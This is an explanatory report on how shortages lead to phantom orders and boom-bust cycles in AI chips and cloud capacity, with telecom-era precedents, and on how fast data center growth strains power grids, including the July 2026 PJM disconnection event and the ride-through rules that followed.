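A second provider is a sensible backup for one office, but it is less reliable if everyone has the same plan. Suppose three equally large providers each run at 75 percent of capacity. If one fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each of those faces demand equal to 112.5 percent of its capacity. Huang and colleagues describe overloads that spread in this way within a single company, including one at Google in 2019 that affected Gmail and lasted more than four hours. The two remaining providers could handle the extra users only if all three normally ran below two thirds of capacity. Companies that are already rationing use are unlikely to leave a third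 of their chips idle on an ordinary day.

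## How shortages lead to over-ordering and then to surplus

Companies that want spare computing capacity have to order chips long before they need them. When they all order at once during a shortage, suppliers receive orders for far more chips than customers will use, and the shortage can turn into a surplus. Supply-chain researchers call this the *bullwhip effect*, in which swings in orders grow as they pass from customers up a supply chain, so a small change in sales becomes a large change in orders at the factory.

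Jay Forrester, an engineer at MIT, described the pattern in *Industrial Dynamics* (1961). In his model, a factory supplies distributors, who supply retailers. Orders and deliveries take time, and every firm keeps stock in proportion to its recent sales. When retail sales rise by 10 percent and stay there, factory output climbs by more than 40 percent before it falls back. Retailers order enough to cover the higher sales, plus extra to raise their stock. Distributors mistake this one-time restocking for lasting demand, raise their own stock to match, and send the factory an even larger order.

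### The beer game

MIT turned the idea into a board game, and *Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987) used it as an experiment. Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a brewery. Every week each player ships beer to the customer below and orders more from the supplier above, and the beer takes several weeks to arrive. A case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and an unfilled order for a case costs a dollar. Players may not discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers want. Customers want four cases a week until week five, then eight a week for the rest of the game.

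Sterman collected 48 games of the beer distribution game and analyzed the 11 with reliable records, played by 44 students and executives. Brewery orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, four times what customers wanted. The variance of the breweries' orders was 5.5 times that of the retailers'. Players first ran out of beer, and their unfilled orders peaked between weeks 20 and 25. A few weeks later they had far too much. On average, teams' costs were ten times what they would have been under a simple ordering rule that used the same information.

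To find out why, Sterman fitted each player's orders to a formula:

order = F + α(S* − S − βQ)

Here F is the sales the player expects, S* the stock the player wants, S the stock on hand, and Q the beer already on order. The fraction α measures how quickly the player tries to close the gap, and β is the share of beer on order that the player takes into account, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The average β was 0.34, so a player who was 12 cases short, with 12 cases already on the way, would still want about eight more. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal each time the waiter passes. Most players blamed outside events for swings that their own orders had caused.

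The problem persists even with better information about customers. In a similar experiment, Croson and Donohue (2006, *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*) told every player how demand would vary and removed the usual business reasons for uneven orders, but the effect still occurred.

### Four sensible reasons to order unevenly

Managers can also cause the bullwhip effect without making mistakes. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) traces it to four causes, each of which can be a rational response to how a supply chain works. If this is right, training managers will not be enough, and firms will have to change the supply chain itself.

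The first cause is forecasting. A firm that receives larger orders raises its forecast and its safety stock, so it orders even more from its supplier, which does the same. Another cause is batching. Firms often order once a month to reduce paperwork and avoid half-empty trucks, so a supplier may get a month of demand in one day. Price changes have a similar effect, because buyers stock up during a discount and then stop buying until they have used what they bought. In the American grocery trade, about 80 percent of transactions between manufacturers and distributors were purchases ahead of need.

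The fourth cause, *shortage gaming*, matters most for AI. Suppose two cloud companies each need 50 chips, but their supplier has only 50 and divides them in proportion to orders. If both order 50, each gets 25. If one orders 100 instead, it gets 33 and its rival gets 17, so the rival has good reason to order 100 too. Each then gets 25 again, but the supplier has orders for 200 chips when the real need is 100. If the supplier expands to meet those orders, the buyers cancel the ones they never needed.

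Computer makers over-ordered memory chips several times in the 1980s when they expected a shortage. According to Lee and colleagues, they placed the same order with several suppliers, bought from whichever delivered first, and canceled the rest. Hewlett-Packard later rationed its LaserJet III printer and could not tell real orders from phantom ones. When the rationing ended, many resellers canceled, and the company lost millions of dollars on excess stock and unnecessary capacity.

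Duplicate orders also lengthen the lead times that suppliers quote. A supplier that makes 100 chips a month and has a backlog of 600 quotes six months. If a second supplier is in the same position and each one's buyers also place their orders with the other, both backlogs double and both suppliers quote a year, which makes ordering early and ordering twice seem even more sensible. Suppliers can discourage duplicate orders by dividing scarce goods according to past purchases, or by making customers pay for what they order.

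### How lead time magnifies the swings

In 2000 Frank Chen, Zvi Drezner, Jennifer Ryan and David Simchi-Levi worked out how large the effect must be for a firm with an ordinary forecasting method. The firm predicts demand by averaging the last p periods. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to L periods of predicted demand, where L is the lead time. If D is demand in the latest period and D′ is demand in the period that has just dropped out of the average, the firm's order is

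q = D + (L/p)(D − D′)

The first term replaces what the firm has just sold. The second adjusts its stock to the new forecast, and it grows with the lead time because the firm has to cover more periods. If demand varies randomly around a constant average, it follows that

Var(q) / Var(D) ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

where Var(q) is the variance of the firm's orders and Var(D) that of its customers' demand. The two sides are equal if the firm keeps no safety stock, and adjusting a safety stock can only add to the swings.

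With a four-period average (p = 4) and a lead time of two periods (L = 2), the variance of orders is at least 2.5 times that of demand. With L = 8, it is at least 13 times as large. These ratios multiply along the supply chain, so two firms in a row with L = 2 produce a variance at least 6.25 times the original. Showing both firms the customers' actual purchases would lower that minimum to 5, so most of the amplification would remain.

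A lasting rise in demand is more misleading. Suppose demand goes from 100 to 110 units and stays there, with L = 8 and p = 4. The firm orders 130 units in each of the next four periods and 110 after that. Its supplier sees orders rise by 30 percent and then fall by 15 percent, even though customer demand never fell.

### The telecom boom and bust, 1996 to 2001

A widely believed forecast can do more damage than any single firm's ordering rule. In the late 1990s, people in the telecom industry often said that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The figure is associated with UUNET, the internet business of the phone company WorldCom, and it appeared in a US Commerce Department report in 1998. Traffic had briefly grown that fast around 1995 and 1996, but Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Over four years,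 doubling every 100 days would multiply traffic by about 25,000, while doubling every year would multiply it by 16.

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened the American market to new competitors, and investors were eager to finance them. Many companies laid fiber-optic cable along the same routes. If ten companies each build enough for a fifth of a market, they build twice what it needs, even if each estimates the market's size correctly. Digging the trench was the main expense, so it made sense for a company to lay many more strands than it could use at first. Engineers also learned to send many wavelengths of light along one strand, which multiplied the capacity of cable already in the ground. By 2001 only a few percent of the long-distance fiber was in use.

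Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, could not get enough parts in 2000. As delivery times grew, some customers ordered the same equipment more than once. In response, Cisco built up stock and committed to buy more parts from its suppliers. Then its customers began to run out of money. Quarterly sales fell 30 percent between the winter and the spring of 2001, and Cisco wrote off about $2.2 billion of inventory and laid off thousands of people.

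Some equipment makers had lent customers money to buy their equipment. Lucent had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to Winstar, which sold wireless connections to office buildings, and Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001. Global Crossing, which had built an international fiber network, went bankrupt in early 2002. WorldCom, which had falsified its accounts, went bankrupt that summer.

Internet traffic kept growing throughout. The companies that failed were right that people would want far more capacity, but they had borrowed as though people would want it immediately. Gad Allon points out in *AI's Great Infrastructure Boom* that much of the idle fiber later carried streaming video, social media and cloud computing.

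### Orders for AI chips, memory and cloud capacity

Allon divides the AI supply chain into three layers with different lead times. Advanced chips take more than six months to make, large data centers usually take one to two years to build, and new grid capacity can take three to five years or longer. Measured in quarters, the lead time is L = 2 for a fast chip order and L = 8 for a slow data center. A company that forecasts from its last four quarters would therefore be in the 2.5-fold and 13-fold cases above, respectively. This is only an illustration, because demand for AI computing is growing steeply and companies plan from more than an average of past sales, but it suggests that orders for buildings and power should overshoot more than orders for chips.

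A simulation by Jan Fransoo and colleagues (2025), which Allon discusses, treats the release of ChatGPT as the shock that started the cycle. In the simulation, orders and deliveries of AI chips rise and fall out of step, with periods of overcapacity likely from 2025 and sustained growth after 2030. Chips were still scarce in the autumn of 2026, so the simulation predicted a surplus at least a year too early.

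Direct evidence of duplicate orders is hard to find, because a duplicate looks like any other order until the buyer cancels it. In *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, Tom's Hardware's outlook for 2026, Bernstein chip analyst Stacy Rasgon says that customers hoard and double-order when lead times stretch, and that chip executives' real visibility into demand is "precisely zero". In the rental market, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* suggests, based on conversations with brokers, that some AI startups may have committed to more servers than they could use.

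Suppliers know about phantom orders, and this makes them cautious. Ben Bajarin of the research firm Creative Strategies told Tom's Hardware that chipmakers fear being stuck, seven or eight years from now, with factories they can't fill. If they build less than customers ask for, they lose less in a bust, but the shortage lasts longer and customers have more reason to exaggerate their orders.

The shortage also raises prices for other buyers. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and a gigabyte of it takes three or four times as many silicon wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. If a manufacturer moves 15 percent of its wafers to fast memory, at three times the wafers per gigabyte, its output of ordinary memory drops by 15 percent and its total output in gigabytes drops by 10 percent. Around the end of 2025, makers of consumer hardware were raising prices. Micron, one of the three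 largest memory makers, closed its consumer business and said it could supply only about half to two thirds of the expected demand from key customers. Large cloud companies can pass higher costs on to their customers, but people buying laptops have to bear those costs themselves.

The strongest evidence of continued shortage comes from cloud contracts. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that its cloud business had sold nearly all of its large blocks of capacity for 2027 and that "a good chunk of '28 is sold out", according to The Information's *AWS Largely Sold Out Of Capacity Into 2028, Jassy Says*. Amazon reserves some capacity for customers who rent by the hour, but users report trouble getting ordinary servers that way at Amazon and other providers, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026).

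A signed contract is better evidence of demand than an order the buyer can cancel for free. But a contract signed during a shortage reflects what the customer expected to need at the time, and some customers may have reserved extra because they feared running out.

### Falling rents in November 2026

Weeks after Jassy's statement, AI chip rents began to fall. The research firm SemiAnalysis told clients in late November that SpaceX, which rents out part of its large AI data centers, had cut its prices. Small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips now rented for between $10 and $12 an hour per chip, down from about $15 and roughly what large customers already paid. Anthropic was also giving up about 50,000 older H200 chips, which SpaceX was offering to new tenants at about $5 an hour, 23 percent below the market rate. Parekh (2026), in the investor newsletter *AI*, cites an index of actual rental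 deals in which rents for three types of Nvidia chip had fallen 9 to 24 percent from their autumn peaks.

The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". A summary by the Chinese news service Cailianshe, *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里* (2026), reports that rents in multi-year contracts for some of the best chips fell 30 to 40 percent within weeks. Rents fell because a new US export rule created a short-term excess of chips in the United States, and because higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centers reduced AI companies' demand.

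By SemiAnalysis's count, contract rents for two of Nvidia's best chips, the B300 and GB300, fell by 10 percent in November, the first monthly fall on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis interprets the fall as a temporary mismatch between supply and demand. For much of 2026, AI laboratories and the largest cloud companies had reserved nearly all new chips for about five years, so few were left to rent for shorter periods. The Chinese business site Wallstreetcn explains in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026) that several new sources of supply then arrived together. A program run by Nvidia and its partners is bringing more than 600 megawatts of computing online, SpaceX is building up to 3 gigawatts, and the export rule has left about 300 megawatts in need of new tenants. Buyers could now reserve 20,000 chips for February 2027.

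Musk answered that only groups of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper, while some tightly connected clusters cost more, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX rents out chips, so Musk has an interest in saying this. But SpaceX was also looking to rent chips for its own model, Grok, provided they were already switched on. A planned data center without power can't meet that need, so working chips can be scarce even when there is a surplus of promised ones.

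The more pessimistic reading is that these are the first signs of a bust. Michael Burry, the investor who bet against American mortgages before 2008, wrote that if the reports were true, the fall had only begun. SemiAnalysis itself expects worldwide spending on AI chips to fall 28 percent in 2028, to $758 billion, according to the Chinese technology site Kuai Keji in *英伟达GPU现需求下滑信号，马斯克公开求购* (2026). That implies about $1.05 trillion in 2027. The two forecasts are compatible, since a mismatch in late 2026 could pass before a larger downturn.

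Spending on chips can fall even while AI use grows every year, because chips last for several years and companies buy new ones mainly to keep up with growth. Suppose the world needs 100 units of computing in one year, 200 the next and 400 the year after. Ignoring worn-out chips, companies buy 100 new units in the second year and 200 in the third. If use then grows by 40 percent, to 560 units, they need only 160 new ones, and chip sales fall by 20 percent. After a year in which use doubles, it has to grow by at least 50 percent the next year to keep chip sales from falling.

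These observations would help tell the two readings apart:

| What to watch | Temporary mismatch | Start of a bust |
|---|---|---|
| Rents for large, fast clusters | Hold steady or rise | Fall, after those for small groups |
| Chips that tenants give back | Find new tenants soon, at a modest discount | Stay idle or keep getting cheaper |
| Canceled or delayed orders | Buyers are waiting for power or buildings | Buyers have chips to spare |
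| Share of installed chips doing useful work | Stays high | Falls |

The last row would be the best test, but companies rarely publish that figure. In early December the evidence favored a mismatch. Rents for one widely used chip, the B200, were still 48 percent higher than in late August, and the market for large clusters seemed tight. But part of the autumn rise may have come from the kind of scramble that produces phantom orders. High borrowing costs don't fit either column well, because they can stop construction even when customers want the chips, as they did in telecom.

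### Who bears the loss

If rents keep falling, the first to lose money will be whoever has committed to pay for chips without a matching commitment from a tenant. SpaceX, for example, got nearly a third of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 from Anthropic, which is due to pay it $3.1 billion a month from December, the Chinese site IT Home reports in *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). After early 2027, the contract can end on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX can then count on only about $9 billion of that rent at any time, for equipment it expects to use for years. Anthropic executives have said the arrangement won't last beyond the middle of 2027, while Musk says Anthropic will very probably want more. A second large tenant, Google, pays $920 million a month under a contract that runs to June 2029.

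The bet also matters to Nvidia. The bank Nomura estimates that SpaceX became Nvidia's largest customer in the second half of 2026 and will take 20 to 40 percent of its main AI server racks next year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic要跑？*.

If chip rental prices fall, a tenant with a five-year contract bears the loss instead of the owner, but only as long as the tenant can pay. If a startup tenant fails, the owner has to rent the chips to someone else at the lower price, and may fail too if it has borrowed heavily.

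Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips, borrowing $800 million at 10 percent interest to be repaid over five years. Its payments are about $211 million a year. If the chips earn $350 million a year in rent and cost $100 million to run, the company has $250 million left and can pay. If rents fall 10 percent, it has $215 million and can barely pay. If they fall 20 percent, it has $180 million, which doesn't cover the payments, and the lender starts to share the loss. The $200 million the company put in gives the lender some protection, but used chips are worth least when many borrowers are trying to sell them.

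Lenders were growing cautious before rents fell. Ma (2026) reports in the Fortune story *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* that a large European bank was close to its lending limit for the technology sector, and that the rating agency S&P had lowered its outlook for Meta. OpenAI cut the target of a funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after investors had committed about $11 billion. The research firm Gartner estimates that data center owners need $8.5 trillion in revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, and that AI will bring in no more than $3.6 trillion.

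The largest cloud companies can absorb a few bad years because they earn money from other businesses, and Bank of America's analysts say strong borrowers still have ample access to capital. The size of these cloud companies makes a telecom-style wave of failures less likely, but smaller firms that rent out chips bought with borrowed money are more exposed. Suppliers that guarantee or finance their customers' projects take back some of the risk, as Lucent did.

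A surplus would help many users by making computing cheaper. Startups and university researchers could rent chips they could not get in 2025. The equipment would also keep some of its value. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it still used Nvidia chips from 2020 to answer requests, and buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. But few of today's chips will be worth running after 11 years, whereas fiber laid in 1999 was still useful in 2010.

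### From surplus back to shortage

After a bust, suppliers and lenders tend to cut back too far. Factories close, experienced builders find other work, and banks that lost money refuse new borrowers. Rasgon told Tom's Hardware that Intel had scrapped older chipmaking machines and sold them "for pennies on the dollar", and then could not meet demand for the products those machines had made. Memory makers were cautious in 2025 partly because of earlier busts.

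Suppose a boom leaves the world with twice as much computing capacity as it needs, while demand keeps growing by 50 percent a year. The surplus lasts ln(2) / ln(1.5), or about 1.7 years. If investors wait until the surplus is gone to order new data centers, which take two years to build, demand will reach 2.25 times capacity before the first one opens. Providers will ration again, giving customers a reason to order more than they need. Investors could avoid this by building through the surplus, but they would have to put money into a falling market, and their lenders would have to agree.

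## What fast data center growth does to the electricity grid

Electricity supply usually takes longer to expand than anything else a data center needs. Fast growth strains a grid in two ways. Over several years, new data centers can need more power than the power plants and power lines can deliver. On any given day, a large group of data centers can disconnect within a minute or two, leaving the grid with more power than it can use.

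### Why the grid takes longer to build

The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) reports in *Key questions on energy and AI* that orders for transformers, which change the voltage of electricity between power lines and buildings, take two to three years on average. The table compares this wait with the time a large data center takes to build.

| What the project needs | Typical wait |
|---|---|
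| The data center itself | 1 to 2 years |
| Transformers | 2 to 3 years |
| Gas turbines for a new power plant | About 5 years |
| A grid connection, in many places | Up to 5 to 10 years |

Connecting a data center to the grid is slow because the grid operator has to study whether its lines can carry the extra power. If they can't, someone has to build new ones, which requires permission from landowners and local governments along the route.

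In November 2026 the IEA projected that data centers worldwide will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). They used 485 in 2025. The 2030 figure equals a steady draw of about 114 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of 114 large nuclear reactors. The IEA also expects data centers' carbon dioxide emissions to rise 70 percent by 2030 (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

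The world as a whole could probably supply the electricity data centers will need. In April the IEA attributed slightly less than 10 percent of the growth in global electricity demand through 2030 to data centers. Supplying them is harder locally because data centers cluster. In some of the main growth markets, the planned projects would together need more power than the whole market now uses at its peak, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). Fewer than 100 large AI projects would need 50 GW, about as much as Britain uses at its peak.

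Peak demand matters because a grid has to meet demand in its busiest hour. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main power grids, forecast in January 2026 that peak summer demand would grow by 224 GW, or 24 percent, over ten years. Utility Dive reports that new data centers account for most of the increase, and that the grids in Texas and the mid-Atlantic states are among those at high risk of insufficient reserves.

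An increase of 224 GW over ten years is about 22 GW a year. If a new plant takes five years, utilities need about 110 GW on order or in reserve at any time to keep up. But they can't be sure of the forecast. A year earlier, NERC had predicted growth of 132 GW, according to POWER Magazine's *NERC Warns Long-Term Grid Reliability Risks Mounting from Surging Demand, Lagging Resources*. The forecast rose by 92 GW in one year, while getting a turbine takes about five.

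### Real and phantom projects in the connection queue

A *connection queue* is the list of projects that have asked to connect to a grid. In December 2024, large customers had asked ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, for 63 GW, about three quarters of it for data centers. Four months later the queue had reached 130 GW, and by January 2026 it was over 230 GW. The most power Texas has ever used at once is 85 GW.

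Most of those 230 GW will probably never be built, for the same reason that chip buyers place phantom orders. A developer who doesn't know which utility can connect a site first may apply to several and build at only one. Others apply in the hope of selling land that already has a connection. Even serious projects request more power than they initially need, because operators fill data centers with servers gradually, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Engineers must study each request, so phantom projects delay real ones, and longer waits encourage more duplicates, as with chips.

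Utilities therefore have to guess how many of the projects in a queue will be built. One way is to estimate the share of projects at each stage of the process that will be completed. If a utility has requests for 100 GW, and data centers typically draw 70 percent of the power they ask for, they would draw about 70 GW even if every project were built.

| | Requests | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
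|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved projects | 10 GW | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Projects under study | 30 GW | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Early inquiries | 60 GW | 2% | 5% | 20% |
| Requests that lead to a data center | | 15 GW | 23 GW | 39 GW |
| Power they draw | | 11 GW | 16 GW | 27 GW |

These guesses are all plausible, but the highest answer is two and a half times the lowest. Most of the difference comes from early inquiries and projects under study, which the utility knows least about. The IEA's projections avoid this problem by starting from the number of servers that manufacturers expect to ship, which is one reason they have changed little while the queues have grown.

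Both kinds of mistake are expensive. Suppose one more gigawatt of power plants and lines costs $200 million a year, and being a gigawatt short costs the region $600 million a year in higher prices and lost business. Let p be the chance that the demand appears. The expected waste from building is $200 million × (1 − p), and the expected loss from not building is $600 million × p. Building is cheaper whenever

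600p > 200(1 − p), or p > 25 percent

A utility that follows this rule will sometimes be right to build for demand that probably won't come. But the people who pay for the unused capacity may have had no part in the decision. When telecom companies laid too much fiber, their investors and lenders bore most of the loss. A regulated utility can usually recover the cost of an approved project through the bills of its customers, including households, while a developer who cancels may lose very little.

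Many grid operators are trying to remove phantom projects from the queue. The IEA lists stricter tests of whether a project is ready, larger upfront payments, tighter deadlines, and rules that connect the projects that are ready first. At $50,000 per megawatt (MW), for example, the deposit for a 500 MW site would be $25 million. Applying to five utilities would tie up $125 million, which a speculator would probably not risk. Large technology companies could easily afford it, so deposits do less to discourage their duplicate applications.

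### When data centers disconnect together

Data centers can also disrupt a grid when they suddenly stop drawing power. This usually begins with a *fault*, such as a short circuit caused by lightning or a loose wire. Automatic switches called circuit breakers cut off the damaged line within a few hundredths of a second. Until they do, the voltage drops across the surrounding area.

Data centers have batteries that take over immediately when the voltage drops, and generators that start if the problem seems likely to last. Protective settings determine how large or long a dip must be before a site switches to batteries. Owners have good reason to make these settings sensitive, because switching costs almost nothing and a crashed server can cost a great deal. But sensitive settings give a data center little *ride-through*, the ability of equipment to stay connected during a brief voltage or frequency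 disturbance.

One data center switching to backup power has little effect on the grid, but if dozens switch at once, power plants are suddenly producing more electricity than customers are using. The plants' generators turn in step, and with less load to hold them back, they speed up. This raises the frequency of the current above the North American standard of 60 cycles a second, or 60 hertz (Hz). Voltage rises too, because lines now carry less current and the equipment that supports voltage under heavy load is still on. If frequency or voltage rises too far, more customers and even power plants may disconnect to protect their equipment.

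### July 22, 2026

The largest event of this kind in the history of PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia, occurred in Northern Virginia, home to the world's largest cluster of data centers. At 7:56 on a Wednesday morning, part of a 230-kilovolt (kV) line pulled free of the sleeve that held it. The apparent cause was overheating from badly tightened bolts, according to the preliminary findings that PJM and the local utility, Dominion, presented in August. Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, gives this sequence:

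| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:56:09 | The line's breakers open, close again at once and reopen |
| 7:56:25 and 7:56:30 | The breaker at each end tries again in turn and reopens |
| 7:56:33 | Data centers drawing 2,970 MW switch to backup power |
| 7:57:25 and 7:57:30 | The breakers make a last attempt and lock open |
| 7:57:40 | Data centers drawing another 1,099 MW switch |
| By 7:59:55 | Automatic equipment and operators have taken several steps to lower the voltage |

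Breakers try to reconnect a line automatically because many faults, such as a lightning strike, clear by themselves. This fault didn't, so each attempt caused another short circuit. The breakers worked as designed and cut off the fault in two or three cycles (33 to 50 thousandths of a second).

According to PJM, high voltage after the first group left the grid caused the second group to leave too. Load across PJM's system fell from 99,984 to 96,205 MW, or about 3.8 percent, and load in Dominion's area fell by 22 percent. The usual figure for the loss is about 3,800 MW, although Dominion's two groups add up to slightly more. Frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM told power plants to produce less and brought supply and demand back within its limits in nine minutes; NERC's standard allows 30. The data centers returned within half an hour.

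PJM said in August that the grid had not suffered significant reliability impacts from the event. When it asked for new rules in November, it said the event had "posed serious threats to the reliability and safety of the grid". The two statements can both be true, since a grid can be in danger without being damaged. But PJM had a reason to stress the danger when asking for new rules, and neither statement shows how close the grid came to a wider failure.

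### Why they all left at once

Two earlier events in Dominion's area, on July 10, 2024, and February 17, 2025, were each less than half as large, with about 1,500 MW lost. NERC investigated the 2024 event in detail. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, summarizes NERC's findings in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*.

A device that protects a power line from lightning had failed, and the breakers' attempts to reconnect the line caused six faults in 82 seconds. Each fault lasted 42 to 66 milliseconds, and voltage nearby dropped to between 25 and 40 percent of normal. Most of the lasting drop in demand, about 1,260 MW, came at the third dip, because many data centers had a protection scheme that switched the site to backup power after three disturbances within a minute. These sites stayed on backup power until somebody reconnected them by hand, which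 took hours.

A utility gains from trying to reconnect a line, and a data center gains from disconnecting from a grid that keeps faltering, but nobody had designed the two schemes to work together. Savalia also points out that companies had copied the same designs from campus to campus, so the sites reacted the same way. If their settings had varied, fewer would have disconnected at the same moment.

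The timing in 2026 looks similar, because the first group disconnected 24 seconds after the first fault, when the breakers had already tried to reconnect several times. But PJM attributes the loss to poor ride-through in general, and Dominion doesn't mention counters in its preliminary findings.

| | July 10, 2024 | July 22, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Load lost | About 1,500 MW | About 3,800 MW |
| Highest frequency | 60.047 Hz | 60.092 Hz |
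| Rise above 60 Hz per 1,000 MW lost | 0.031 Hz | 0.024 Hz |
| Return of the data centers | Hours, for most | Within 30 minutes |

The frequency rose roughly in proportion to the size of the loss, which allows a rough estimate for a larger one. PJM serves about 10 GW of large computing sites and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030 (PJM, 2026). The July event involved 38 percent of today's total. If 38 percent of 40 GW disconnected at once, the loss would be about 15 GW, and the frequency would rise by 0.37 to 0.47 Hz, four or five times as much as in July. This is probably too pessimistic, since new sites will be spread over a larger area and a single fault would reach fewer of them. It also assumes that nobody improves the settings. However, the estimate covers only frequency, and in July local voltage caused the second group to disconnect.

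AI data centers also cause problems for grid operators because their power use can repeatedly swing by more than half of their rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA. These swings happen because thousands of chips start and stop work together. On-site batteries can smooth them.

### How long the response took

Before 2026, NERC's mandatory standards didn't apply to data centers, which the rules treated as ordinary customers. NERC started with voluntary measures. *NERC Large Load Actions* (Lauby, 2026) describes its three levels of alerts. Level 1 only informs, Level 2 recommends steps, and Level 3 lists steps that NERC considers essential. Grid companies must respond to Level 2 and Level 3 alerts, but face no penalty for not taking the steps.

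| Date | Step | Months since the 2024 event |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | NERC publishes its review of the event | 6 |
| September 9, 2025 | NERC issues a Level 2 alert | 14 |
| May 4, 2026 | NERC issues a Level 3 alert | 22 |
| July 16, 2026 | Federal regulators order binding standards | 24 |
| August 1, 2026 | Ride-through rules take effect in Texas | 25 |
| November 16, 2026 | PJM proposes its own ride-through rules | 28 |
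| January 16, 2027 | PJM's proposed starting date | 30 |
| January 16, 2028 | PJM's proposed deadline for existing sites | 42 |

Responses to the 2025 alert showed that grid companies generally lacked adequate procedures for dealing with large computing sites, according to NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026). The Level 3 alert therefore listed seven essential actions, including collecting data centers' protective settings, installing devices that record how sites respond to faults, and preparing ways for grid operators to contact the sites.

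The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates power transmission between states, ordered NERC to submit binding standards by December 31, 2026. The order came six days before the largest disconnection. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) had already set a goal of adopting a standard in December, so the order mainly made an existing plan mandatory.

The reliability standards passed their final ballot in October and cover sites of at least 50 MW that connect at 100 kV or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). An earlier draft started at 20 MW and 60 kV. NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). NERC's first phase covers connection requirements and the data planners need. It doesn't set a minimum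 level of ride-through, which NERC expects to add in 2027.

PJM's proposal would set a binding ride-through rule for new and existing sites of 50 MW or more. PJM says compliance would have reduced the effects of the July event. New sites would have to show compliance before connecting, and existing sites would have a year to comply. If FERC accepts the dates, the region's first binding ride-through rule will take effect 30 months after the first large event, and older sites will have to comply 42 months after it. A developer can plan and build a large data center in less time than that.

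Grid operators had seen this problem before, which makes the delay look longer. According to PJM, wind and solar plants once had equipment that disconnected during minor disturbances, and PJM and its members approved voluntary guidelines for them in 2019. David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, said "you really need these requirements in place before the load comes on the system." Designers can meet a rule for new sites with some planning, but applying one to existing sites means changing equipment in buildings full of running servers.

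### Ride-through rules and their cost

Ride-through rules directly address sudden disconnection, and they need not interrupt computing. A site can cover a voltage dip with its batteries and return to grid power as soon as the voltage recovers. Some buildings need only new settings to do this. Others need changes to the manufacturer's software or a redesign that takes years, and Savalia thinks some existing equipment can't do it at all. PJM's one-year deadline may therefore be too short for the oldest sites.

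Texas will provide the first evidence of whether the rules slow construction. In *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability*, Alan Cooper (2026) writes that the first sites built to the Texas standard are about to open, and that they prove clear rules can protect the grid without slowing the market. Cooper is the chief executive of ON.energy, which sells power equipment, and a few sites that haven't opened yet can't prove much. Still, developers chose to build them in a state where a strict rule was on the way.

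Data center owners have a reason to cooperate. When ERCOT has no reliable information about a site, it tells planners to assume the site will disconnect if voltage falls below 75 percent of normal for 20 milliseconds, and won't reconnect. All six faults in 2024 would have met those conditions. A site with better, documented equipment gets credit for it in the studies that determine whether the grid can take more load.

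Better ride-through does not relieve a shortage of power plants. Grid operators have to address that by adding supply or persuading data centers to use less power when supply is short.

### Curtailable connections

One way to connect a data center sooner is to offer it a *curtailable* connection, which lets the grid operator cut its supply in the busiest hours. Suppose a region can supply 90 GW and its demand peaks at 85. New data centers that draw a steady 10 GW would push the peak to 95, which is 5 GW too much. But the region would run short only when other demand exceeds 80 GW. If that happens 200 hours a year and the data centers give up an average of 2.5 GW in those hours, they would lose 500 gigawatt-hours, or 0.6 percent of the 87,600 they would otherwise use in a year. The region could then connect all 10 GW without building a new power plant.

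Even a 0.6 percent curtailment is expensive per kilowatt-hour, because AI data centers cost so much. The IEA puts the cost of an advanced one at $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, including its computers. Spread over five years, $45,000 comes to about a dollar for each hour a kilowatt of capacity stands idle, more than ten times a typical industrial price for a kilowatt-hour, so owners will prefer to switch to batteries or generators when they can. But a finished data center that waits a year for its connection stands idle for 8,760 hours, compared with the equivalent of 50 under curtailment, so a curtailable connection that avoids the wait is still a bargain.

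The arrangement works only if operators can rely on the cuts. It also moves some of the shortage to users of AI services if a site has no backup and has to reduce its computing.

### On-site power

A developer can avoid the queue for a grid connection by building a gas plant next to the data center. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of IEA slides, puts proposed projects of this kind in the United States at 47 GW. Satellite images suggest that about a fifth have started clearing land or building. The IEA estimates that on-site gas may supply 15 to 27 GW worldwide by 2030.

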